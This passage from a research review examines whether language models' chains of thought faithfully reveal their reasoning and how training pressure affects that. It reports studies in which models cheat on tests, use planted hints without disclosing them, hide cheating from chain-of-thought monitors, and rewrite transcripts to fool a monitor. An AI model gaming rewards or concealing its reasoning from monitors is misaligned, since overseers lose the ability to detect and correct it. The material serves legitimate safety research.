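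On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, long before the reading model could tell which answer the chain would reach. The models kept writing as if they had not yet settled on an answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, so the models seem to have relied on their written reasoning. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

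Even on hard questions, a model can write much of its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on several harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer that its method recorded. That text may still be useful, because a model that rechecks a correct sum will keep its answer, but the same check would have changed a wrong one.

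Truncation also removes information, not only reasoning. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence that gave away the answer into otherwise unchanged chains. The score on a standard truncation test ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put the sentence. They prefer to shuffle the lines of the chain and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, which gave scores between 0.07 and 0.12 in the same experiment. Shuffling can miss some reliance on the chain, since a model could use every item in a list of independent facts without depending on their order.

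Probes can also mislead by detecting the word a model is about to write instead of a decision it has made, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time. Another, trained to find the eventual answer, succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In a different model working on MMLU questions, however, the final answer was much easier to detect than the next candidate. The objection is a reason for caution about probes, but it does not overturn the MMLU result of Boppana and colleagues, which the forced answers also support.

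### Changing a step

Truncation tests whether a model needs the rest of its chain. Researchers can also test whether it follows what the chain contains. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the 41 in the sum of the primes became 40, the model might finish at 76, correct the error, or reach 77 without mentioning the error.

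The table shows how often three models followed the altered step to a wrong answer, with their normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

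Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. The kind of error does not explain this, because when Jia and Mu altered numbers, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The exact rates are less certain. Human annotators who checked a random sample counted fewer followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels did (24% instead of 44%), though still more than on the easier tests.

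The DeepSeek model followed errors much less often. It had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, whose chains contain a lot of rechecking. A model that catches an error must have used the text containing it, so a low rate of following errors does not show that the chain is irrelevant. Jia and Mu tried to separate corrections from cases where the model silently ignored the error, but the result depended almost entirely on their instructions to the judging model. One set classified 4% of the recovered answers as silent, and another classified 89% as silent.

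### Planting a hint

A typical hint is "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B". Researchers count only cases where the hint makes the model switch to B.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

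Anthropic also found that outcome-based RL modestly increased the rate of disclosure before it levelled off. In another experiment, RL taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, and their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This result is more worrying for oversight because training created a new behaviour that the chains almost never revealed. Copying an answer from a hint takes little reasoning, and mentioning the hint earns no extra reward.

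A later experiment by Yu, Chen and colleagues found no improvement. When they trained the small model Gemma-3-4B on outcomes alone, its average disclosure of hints went from 20.2% to 18.8%. The effect was not consistent across types of hint. Disclosure fell from 12.9% to 8.1% for hints about the grader, but rose from 11.1% to 16.0% for hints hidden in the question's metadata.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation.

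DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints that came from supposedly unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of hints about their own earlier answers. A different method of judging raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but even at the higher figure, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's chains left out a hint that had changed the answer.

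Reading the chain was still a much better way to detect the hint than reading only the answer. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final responses. For gpt-oss-120b, it found them in 93% of the chains and none of the final responses.

### What a missing hint can mean

A chain that never mentions the professor may still be how the professor's opinion affected the answer. For example, the hint might lead the model to collect arguments for B, and those arguments might then persuade it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate this route from the hint's direct influence by mixing prompts and chains:

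direct effect = P(B | prompt with hint, original chain) − P(B | original prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = P(B | original prompt, chain written with hint) − P(B | original prompt, original chain)

Suppose B has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises it to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. Keeping the original prompt but using the chain the model wrote when given the hint raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. The chain therefore has a large effect on the answer, even if it never mentions a professor.

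Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in three small models, and in several tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. They argue that many chains that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair objection to using the test to measure reliance, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who would see a sincere-looking argument for B and no sign of what prompted it.

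Across 16 chains sampled for the same question, Gemma-3-4B had nearly a 90% chance of acknowledging the professor at least once, but extra attempts barely raised that chance when the answer was marked by black squares or hidden in metadata. However, an overseer normally sees only one attempt, and the model that judged these acknowledgements made many mistakes.

Hint tests can also understate faithfulness, because a model with unstable answers may switch to the hinted answer by chance and be wrongly scored as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. They cover only the influences researchers thought to plant.

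### Measuring reliance during training

Tests of finished models cannot isolate the effect of RLVR, because developers combine it with other kinds of training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore used two scores to measure the same models' chains of thought before and after RLVR.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of the truncation test. Let the chain have T tokens, and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its own final answer after only the first k of them. Then

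CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probabilities differ. For a yes/no outcome it can be written with the binary entropy H:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2.

With base-2 logarithms, this measure is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table shows it for the sum of the primes, with cuts at four points instead of at every token.

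| Part of the chain kept | Model that works out 77 in the text | JS | Model that already knows 77 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| First half | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All of it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **CIR** | | **0.30** | | **0.004** |

Both models might write exactly the same addition, and both end up equally sure of 77. Only the first one needs the text.

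Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the chain t, leaving t′, and give t′ to a second language model, the verifier, with and without the question q:

SR = 1 if the verifier's answer from q and t′ equals its answer from t′ alone, and 0 otherwise.

If the chain contains "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17, then 28, 41, 58, and finally add 19", the verifier can reach 77 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the chain is only "List the relevant numbers and add them up", the verifier can reach 77 only when given the question, so SR is 0. Averaging SR over many problems gives a score between 0 and 1.

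A model that already knows the answer can still write a textbook derivation, which gives low CIR and high SR. CIR is high and SR is low when a model depends heavily on notes that skip too many steps for anyone else to follow. Neither score is a complete test, but low scores are stronger evidence than high ones. Cutting a chain to measure CIR also removes information, and SR can be 1 even when steps are missing.

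### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can generate and check. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the reward depended on the answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means that cutting the chain hardly affected the answer. Higher accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that a model relies more on its reasoning. But the scores fell on slightly less than half of the tasks, so the results don't show that RLVR generally makes models rely less on it.

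Some chains of thought became nearly empty. On a task about transforming grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan without any intermediate grids. Yu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, which ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, as its entire reasoning for one kind of number puzzle.

To test whether the reasoning had helped, they then trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the models that wrote no reasoning, but they were 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't require cutting or editing any chains. It shows that low scores mostly occurred on tasks where reasoning was unnecessary.

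CIR and SR reliably rose only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. A plausible explanation is that a model can improve modestly through shortcuts, but has to learn a working method to go from failing at a task to mostly solving it.

The 50-point line is not a general rule. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks with low scores before training rarely improved. Showing the model example chains first, or rewarding CIR and SR directly, raised both scores, so the low scores on these tasks were avoidable.

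### Better chains that the model no longer needs

RLVR can improve a model's chain of thought while making the model depend on it less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied models that write about an image's quality and then score it. They replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning about a different image and measured the rank correlation between the resulting scores and human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

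| Model | With its own reasoning | With reasoning about another image |
|---|---|---|
| 7B before RLVR | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B after RLVR | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 32B before RLVR | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B after RLVR | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, the wrong text completely misled both models. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model largely ignored it and relied on the image. Training also improved that model's chains. When Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the new chains to the untrained model, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model reached 0.88 even with the untrained model's chains, so it did not need the better ones.

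Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler hardly hurt the performance of any of these models, including the untrained ones. A chain of thought could therefore mislead them even though they didn't need one. They didn't need one partly because the model can still see the image while scoring it, and judging a blurry photograph may not take many steps. In a long proof, the model has no such alternative to using its own intermediate results.

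### Where early gains in monitorability come from

Monitorability often improves early in RLVR, as OpenAI saw in two of its large runs, which may seem odd if reliance does not reliably increase. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, using Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained copies on different kinds of data and measured monitorability with OpenAI's g-mean², mostly using hint tests. The table gives the average gains for the two models on a selection of tests.

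| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early, and its size depended on the training data. The early figures somewhat overstate the gain because they use the best result from several snapshots, which would look like an improvement from random variation alone. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training on instructions with checkable constraints helped most at first, while a mixture of all four kinds of data kept helping for longer. Science training made Qwen3-4B less monitorable on programming questions.

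Monitorability sometimes rose with capability and sometimes fell, depending on the model and subject, so greater capability alone does not explain the gains. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its chains of thought easier to monitor but reduced its performance on other tasks.

Two other changes were better predictors of how easy a snapshot was to monitor. One was a drop in entropy, meaning that the model chose its tokens more predictably. Snapshots with lower entropy were usually easier to monitor, and for the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82. RLVR seems to concentrate the model's output on fewer patterns of reasoning, which may be easier for a monitor to interpret.

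The other predictor was attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. Monitorability was higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt. It was lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the gains came from greater reliance on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give "a false sense of monitorability". In most of their tests the hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying any more on its reasoning.

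The evidence against reliance is not conclusive. Attention weights do not establish what caused an answer, and another test in the same study suggests that models do rely on their written reasoning. This test changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the final answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, snapshots that did well on this test were usually also more monitorable, though the pattern was less consistent in the smaller model.

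Monitorability also varied with problem difficulty and the limit on response length. Training the smaller model on problems it rarely solved gave an average monitorability of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. Raising the response limit during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This does not directly conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer chains are easier to monitor, because OpenAI changed how long an already trained model thinks.

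### Why the findings differ

Task difficulty accounts for much of the disagreement because it affects the tests differently. Boppana and colleagues and Jia and Mu found that models depend more on their chains when questions are harder, while Xiong and colleagues found that hard questions make models less monitorable. Both can be true. A model may need its chain to solve a hard question properly, but a hint is also more useful on a hard question, and the model may follow it without saying so. The first effect appears when researchers interfere with the chain, and the second appears when they plant a hint.

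The studies also started from different models. Yu and colleagues used models that had not yet learned to write long reasoning, and often found the same weaknesses after RLVR as before it. Xiong and colleagues started from models that already wrote long chains. The DeepSeek model that Jia and Mu tested resisted planted errors largely because it had inherited a habit of rechecking, rather than because it ignored its chain.

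What counts as reliance depends on the measure. A model can need its chain, follow it when it is wrong, or disclose in it what influenced the answer. The image-scoring models show that a model can follow its chain without needing it, and the professor's hint shows that a model can use a chain that doesn't mention the hint. Whether the model needs the text matters most to an overseer who wants to catch a long plan, while disclosure is more relevant to one who wants to know whether a user's opinion swayed the answer.

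### What small models can say about large ones

Most experiments that isolate RLVR use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These experiments disprove the general claim that rewarding correct answers makes a model depend on its written reasoning, but they do not show how often larger models trained on the same kind of reward learn to answer without relying on their chains of thought.

The limited evidence on model size is mixed. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues detected the final answer earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, presumably because they already knew more of the answers. In the image study, however, the 32-billion-parameter model stayed more dependent on its chain after RLVR than the smaller one. Yu and colleagues found that more tasks ended with a higher SR in their 7-billion-parameter model, although CIR was still close to zero on some of them.

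Frontier developers also train on much harder problems than most of these studies used, and models are more likely to need written steps for such problems. This makes them more likely to rely on the reasoning they write, as long as they can't use a shortcut to pass the checker. But a calculation that one model has to write out may be easy enough for its successor to do internally, and the successor's chain of thought could look exactly the same. Developers would therefore have to repeat these tests for each new model, on the tasks where they intend to trust its reasoning.

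## What happens to faithfulness when the visible text is itself optimised?

Penalising a model for plans to cheat that appear in its chain of thought risks obfuscation, in which the model goes on cheating but its chain no longer reveals it. Such a penalty is one form of text pressure, meaning any training signal that directly or indirectly rewards or penalises the content or style of the chain.

### Honesty or silence

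Suppose honest work on a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time and cheating passes them 90%. A monitor reads the chain and subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the chain mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the chain mentions | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cheating that the chain does not mention | 0.9 | 0.9 |

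Without the monitor, open and silent cheating get the same reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. With the monitor, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, as the developer intended, but silent cheating gets the most. Any penalty gives the model a reason to cheat silently rather than openly. Increasing the penalty does not help, because no penalty on the text alone can make the reward for honest work higher than the reward for silent cheating.

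Training can still produce an honest model, because it only reinforces behaviour that the model tries. Suppose the model works honestly in half of its attempts and cheats openly in the other half. The average reward is 0.35, with honest work 0.05 above average and open cheating 0.05 below, so honest work gradually replaces open cheating. But if the model cheats silently in one attempt in a hundred, that attempt is about 0.54 above average, compared with 0.04 for an honest one, and the update reinforces it about twelve times as strongly.

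A group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of including a silent cheat if silent cheats make up 1% of attempts, but only a 0.16% chance if they make up one in 10,000. Whether honest work or silent cheating replaces open cheating therefore depends on how soon silent cheats appear. As honest work becomes more common, the model cheats less and has fewer chances to leave the cheating out of its chain, but if enough silent cheats appear before that happens, they take over. Honesty is also the less stable outcome, because even in a fully honest model a silent cheat would earn 0.5 more than average, and longer training gives the model more chances to produce one.

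A monitor that also reads the model's actions could change this if it catches enough silent cheats. When it catches a share c of them, silent cheating earns an average reward of 0.9 − 0.6c. This falls below 0.4 only if c is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

### A monitor inside the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI first measured how well a monitor worked when it had no influence on the reward. While a frontier model was training on programming tasks, the weaker GPT-4o read its attempts and looked for cheating. The frontier model found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip the tests. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many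 instances the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the chain made the monitor much better at catching these tricks, even though they were visible in the code. It also helped the monitor find tricks that worked only on particular problems, although nobody knows how many of those it missed. In the earlier example, if a monitor that read only actions caught 60% of silent cheats, silent cheating would still earn 0.54, more than honest work.

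The researchers then made a monitor's verdict part of the reward for a less advanced model. The model had to repair a small codebase until the tests passed, and it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers restored the original tests. They rewarded one copy of the model only for passing the tests, while a second copy also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

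The first copy cheated more and more as training went on, and it stated its plan openly in its chains. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all of its cheating. The second copy cheated less overall and produced more genuine solutions throughout. Early in training, the pressure on the chain clearly helped, because it made the model more capable without making it cheat more. Later, the second copy still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor caught almost none of it.

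A developer who relied only on the monitor would have seen the warnings disappear and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Baker and colleagues could tell whether it had because they had designed tasks that let them check for cheating independently. A developer with such a check for every task could stop training before obfuscation began, but could also put the check in the reward and would then have much less need to penalise the chain of thought.

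The researchers also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it as a filter afterwards. The model attempted each problem until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 times. From about a quarter of the way through training, solutions accepted from the copy trained against the monitor were increasingly likely to be cheats, while those accepted from the ordinary copy rarely were. However, filtering the ordinary copy took many attempts. By midway through training, it cheated so much and so openly that it often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

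Obfuscation was easier in this experiment than it would often be, because the cheat was simple and the monitor could not see the edited tests. Baker and colleagues expect that, at least for now, complicated cheats would be harder to carry out without writing about them. The result therefore shows only that a penalty on the chain of thought can lead a model to hide simple misbehaviour.

### Pressure that reaches the chain through the answer

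Training a model to give polite or cautious answers can change its chain of thought even without direct penalties on the chain, because the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues mention this risk for models trained to follow usage policies in their answers.

Training on the answer can affect the chain by a second route, because the answer depends on the chain. Suppose a model cheats and then describes its work to the user. The description admits the cheating 50% of the time when the chain mentions it and 5% of the time when the chain does not. A grader that reads only the description subtracts 0.6 for an admission, so rollouts whose chains mention cheating lose 0.30 on average and the others lose 0.03. The chain's tokens share the rollout's advantage, so training favours chains that do not mention cheating, even though no grader reads them.

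Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that this kind of spillover does occur but does not quantify it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several studies, including Drori and colleagues (2025), in which chains of thought became less informative under training pressure from monitors.

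Yan and Hewitt's experiment shows that a chain of thought can be uninformative even when no monitor is used in training. They trained three models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, on tasks where the reward depended only on the output and contradicted the instructions. In one task, the model was told to stay under a word limit but rewarded for going over it. In another, it was told to score two responses that people had liked equally, but rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude. In the third, it was told to write a correct program but rewarded for one that passed some of its tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

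| Task | Outputs that followed the flawed reward | The same, after training with the correct reward | Monitorability (g-mean²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Scoring two responses | 98% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Programming | 62% | 14% | 0.16 |

The figures are averages over the three models. A monitor that read the task and the chain, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flawed reward. On the word-limit task, the chains mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, while the outputs could be three times too long. Anyone could have caught this by counting the words, so the study shows a failure of the chain, not of oversight in general.

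In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model trained without text pressure wrote about its cheating in its chain of thought almost every time. The difference probably comes from how much planning the behaviour needs. Tampering with tests takes several deliberate steps in a codebase, but a model can learn to write too much, or to give Gemini a higher score, as a habit that needs no planning, while still writing about the instructions in its chain. Training without text pressure therefore does not guarantee an informative chain.

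Developers can also put optimisation pressure on the chain by acting on what a monitor finds. Suppose a model exploits flaws in 100 tasks, openly in 90 and silently in 10. If the developer repairs the 90 tasks that the monitor flags, cheating falls by 90%, but all the remaining cheating is silent, and further training reinforces it. Baker and colleagues repaired tasks in this way during OpenAI's frontier run. They found no sign of this effect but regarded it as a real possibility. They raised a similar concern about showing users a summary of the chain and then training on their preferences between responses.

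### Learning from selected chains

Developers often fine-tune a model on example chains before or after RL, which shapes the text more directly than any reward. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, a method for teaching models safety rules, the examples include chains that contain the rules and reasoning about how to apply them. The model learns to reproduce these chains along with the answers.

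Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to consult the rules, but filtering them carries a risk. If developers discard every example whose chain states an unpleasant motive, the model sees only chains that don't state one, including some where the motive may still have been present. Baker and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could introduce chains that are harder to monitor and that RL could then reinforce them.

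The effect can pass from one model to the next. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that the model learned early in training from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Filters that could read the chain had also selected some of the fine-tuning data. A new model's reasoning could therefore reflect a reward given to an earlier model, even if the new model's own RL never rewarded the chain.

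### Chains that graders read by mistake

Anthropic does not intend to reward or penalise chains of thought, but it disclosed in the same report that a technical error had let the reward code read them in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

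A grader's access to the chain creates pressure only if the chain's contents can change the reward. A checker that compares the final answer with 77 gives the same reward whatever the chain contains. Some of the affected graders, however, were preference models, which score how good a response seems, and an alarming chain could lower that score. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning but thought some effect plausible.

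Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two other such incidents. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The other incident involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the chain of thought.

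Anthropic later found more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes new estimates that the company published in August:

| Model | RL episodes in which the reward calculation had access to the chain |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic then used for training. The new estimates are also minimums. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed, "only to discover additional sources". The financial site Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

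According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, although it sees no evidence that the model's chains became less faithful. The main evidence of damage comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In April, Anthropic reported that the success rate in transcripts with long chains had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That rate is still low, and the test alone cannot identify the cause of the rise because Mythos Preview differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

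OpenAI made a similar mistake when it trained several recent models with graders that could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this happened in 1.5% of attempts in the affected training stage. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently not putting this kind of training pressure on the chain of thought, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge.

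OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. It found no easily measured difference between the rewards from graders that could read the chain and those from graders that could not. The models' scores on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

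Redwood Research, which reviewed the findings at OpenAI's invitation, mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose a model's chain mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives a lower reward only then. That is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

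of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetical slip.) Neither the average reward nor the monitorability score would visibly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire.

Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at about 3%. Even if it did, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But overseers would lose an early warning that the model had bad goals.

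A small share of a frontier run can still be a lot of training. Redwood suggests the run may have included ten trillion tokens. If reading the chain changed the grader's score in 1% of the affected attempts, 1.5 billion tokens would have carried some text pressure, about a twelfth of the tokens the trainer processed in the Olmo 3 run. OpenAI tested whether such amounts matter by deliberately grading chains in separate experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it measured, including how confident the chain sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but doubts that the results carry over to rare admissions of bad motives, which may respond to pressure at a different speed.

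Developers could detect most leaks of this kind with little effort. As one test, Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks.

### When does text pressure do harm?

A text reward can be aligned with the task, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. It is aligned if the text it favours also helps the model succeed. For example, a text reward could favour writing out the running totals 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on when the model adds up primes. A text reward is orthogonal if it neither helps nor hinders success. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward was close to this, since it hardly affected accuracy in mathematics. A text reward is in conflict with the task if the model cannot truthfully describe the most successful behaviour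 without losing reward, as with the cheating in the first example.

Optimising the visible text is dangerous when the reward for the chain conflicts with the reward for the output. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) for the finding that chains can become obfuscated in this case.

Whether the penalty does harm depends on the task. If the developer repaired the tests so that cheating passed only 30% of the time, silent cheating would earn 0.3 and honest work 0.4. Training would then favour honesty whether or not the chain mentioned cheating, and the monitor's penalty would only speed this up. Text pressure is therefore safest where the rest of the reward already favours honest work. But developers most want to use a monitor where they suspect flaws in the reward that they cannot find, and there they cannot rule out a conflict between the penalty and the rest of the reward.

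A text reward can also be orthogonal to the task and still harm oversight. A model can solve a problem equally well whether or not it mentions that a professor's opinion influenced its answer. If a grader slightly prefers chains that sound independent, training can remove the mention without reducing accuracy. Overseers therefore need to check whether a reward conflicts with disclosure as well as with the task.

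The amount of optimisation matters too. The model in Baker and colleagues' experiment improved at first and began to obfuscate later, which fits the idea of a race between honest work and silent cheating. Anthropic saw a similar contrast when it tested the monitor it uses to look for cheating during RL. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of known cheats to make them harder to detect. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every cheat as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning, it rated about 40% of the cheats as less than severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. The test would be more relevant to a developer that did put its monitor into the reward, because RL also consists of many attempts with feedback.

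The last condition is whether the model needs the text to solve the problem. In Redwood's view, training against the chain mostly affects whether a model writes down thoughts it could have left out, and does much less to help it solve hard problems without writing. Remarks about motives, graders and hints are therefore more likely to disappear than the intermediate steps of a long plan.

Some researchers have tried to reverse the incentive by rewarding informative chains, among them *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). The details of such a reward matter. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds something to the prompt that may sway the model towards a particular answer, then gives these rewards:

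| | Chain admits the influence | Chain does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the suggested answer | +4 | −2 |
| Model gives another answer | −2 | 0 |

A model now loses 6 points if it stays silent about a real influence, which is the usual way to avoid conflict between text and task. But a model that ignores the suggestion scores 0, while one that follows it and admits this scores 4. On its own, the formula would therefore teach a model to follow suggestions as well as to admit their influence.

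### Is readable reasoning a product of pressure?

The wording of o3's chains drifted far from ordinary English, while Claude's chains have stayed easy to read. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?* quotes a study by Jozdien in which Claude was the only family trained with outcome-based RL that did not often produce illegible chains. A faulty provider probably had a large effect on the study's DeepSeek-R1 results, so the contrast may be smaller than the study suggests.

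Claude's chains of thought have been under pressure for several model generations from fine-tuning on older models' transcripts, accidental grading of the chains, and spillover from training on answers. If this pressure made the chains readable, their readability is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards. The same pressure may also have removed things an overseer would want to read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to spillover, and perhaps to the fine-tuning examples, and considers accidental grading a minor cause.

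The history of optimisation pressure on the chain of thought is well documented, but its effect on readability is not. Sceptics point out that a grader that can see the chain but has no instructions about it may do little to make it clearer, and that o3's text seems to have become more repetitive after fine-tuning.

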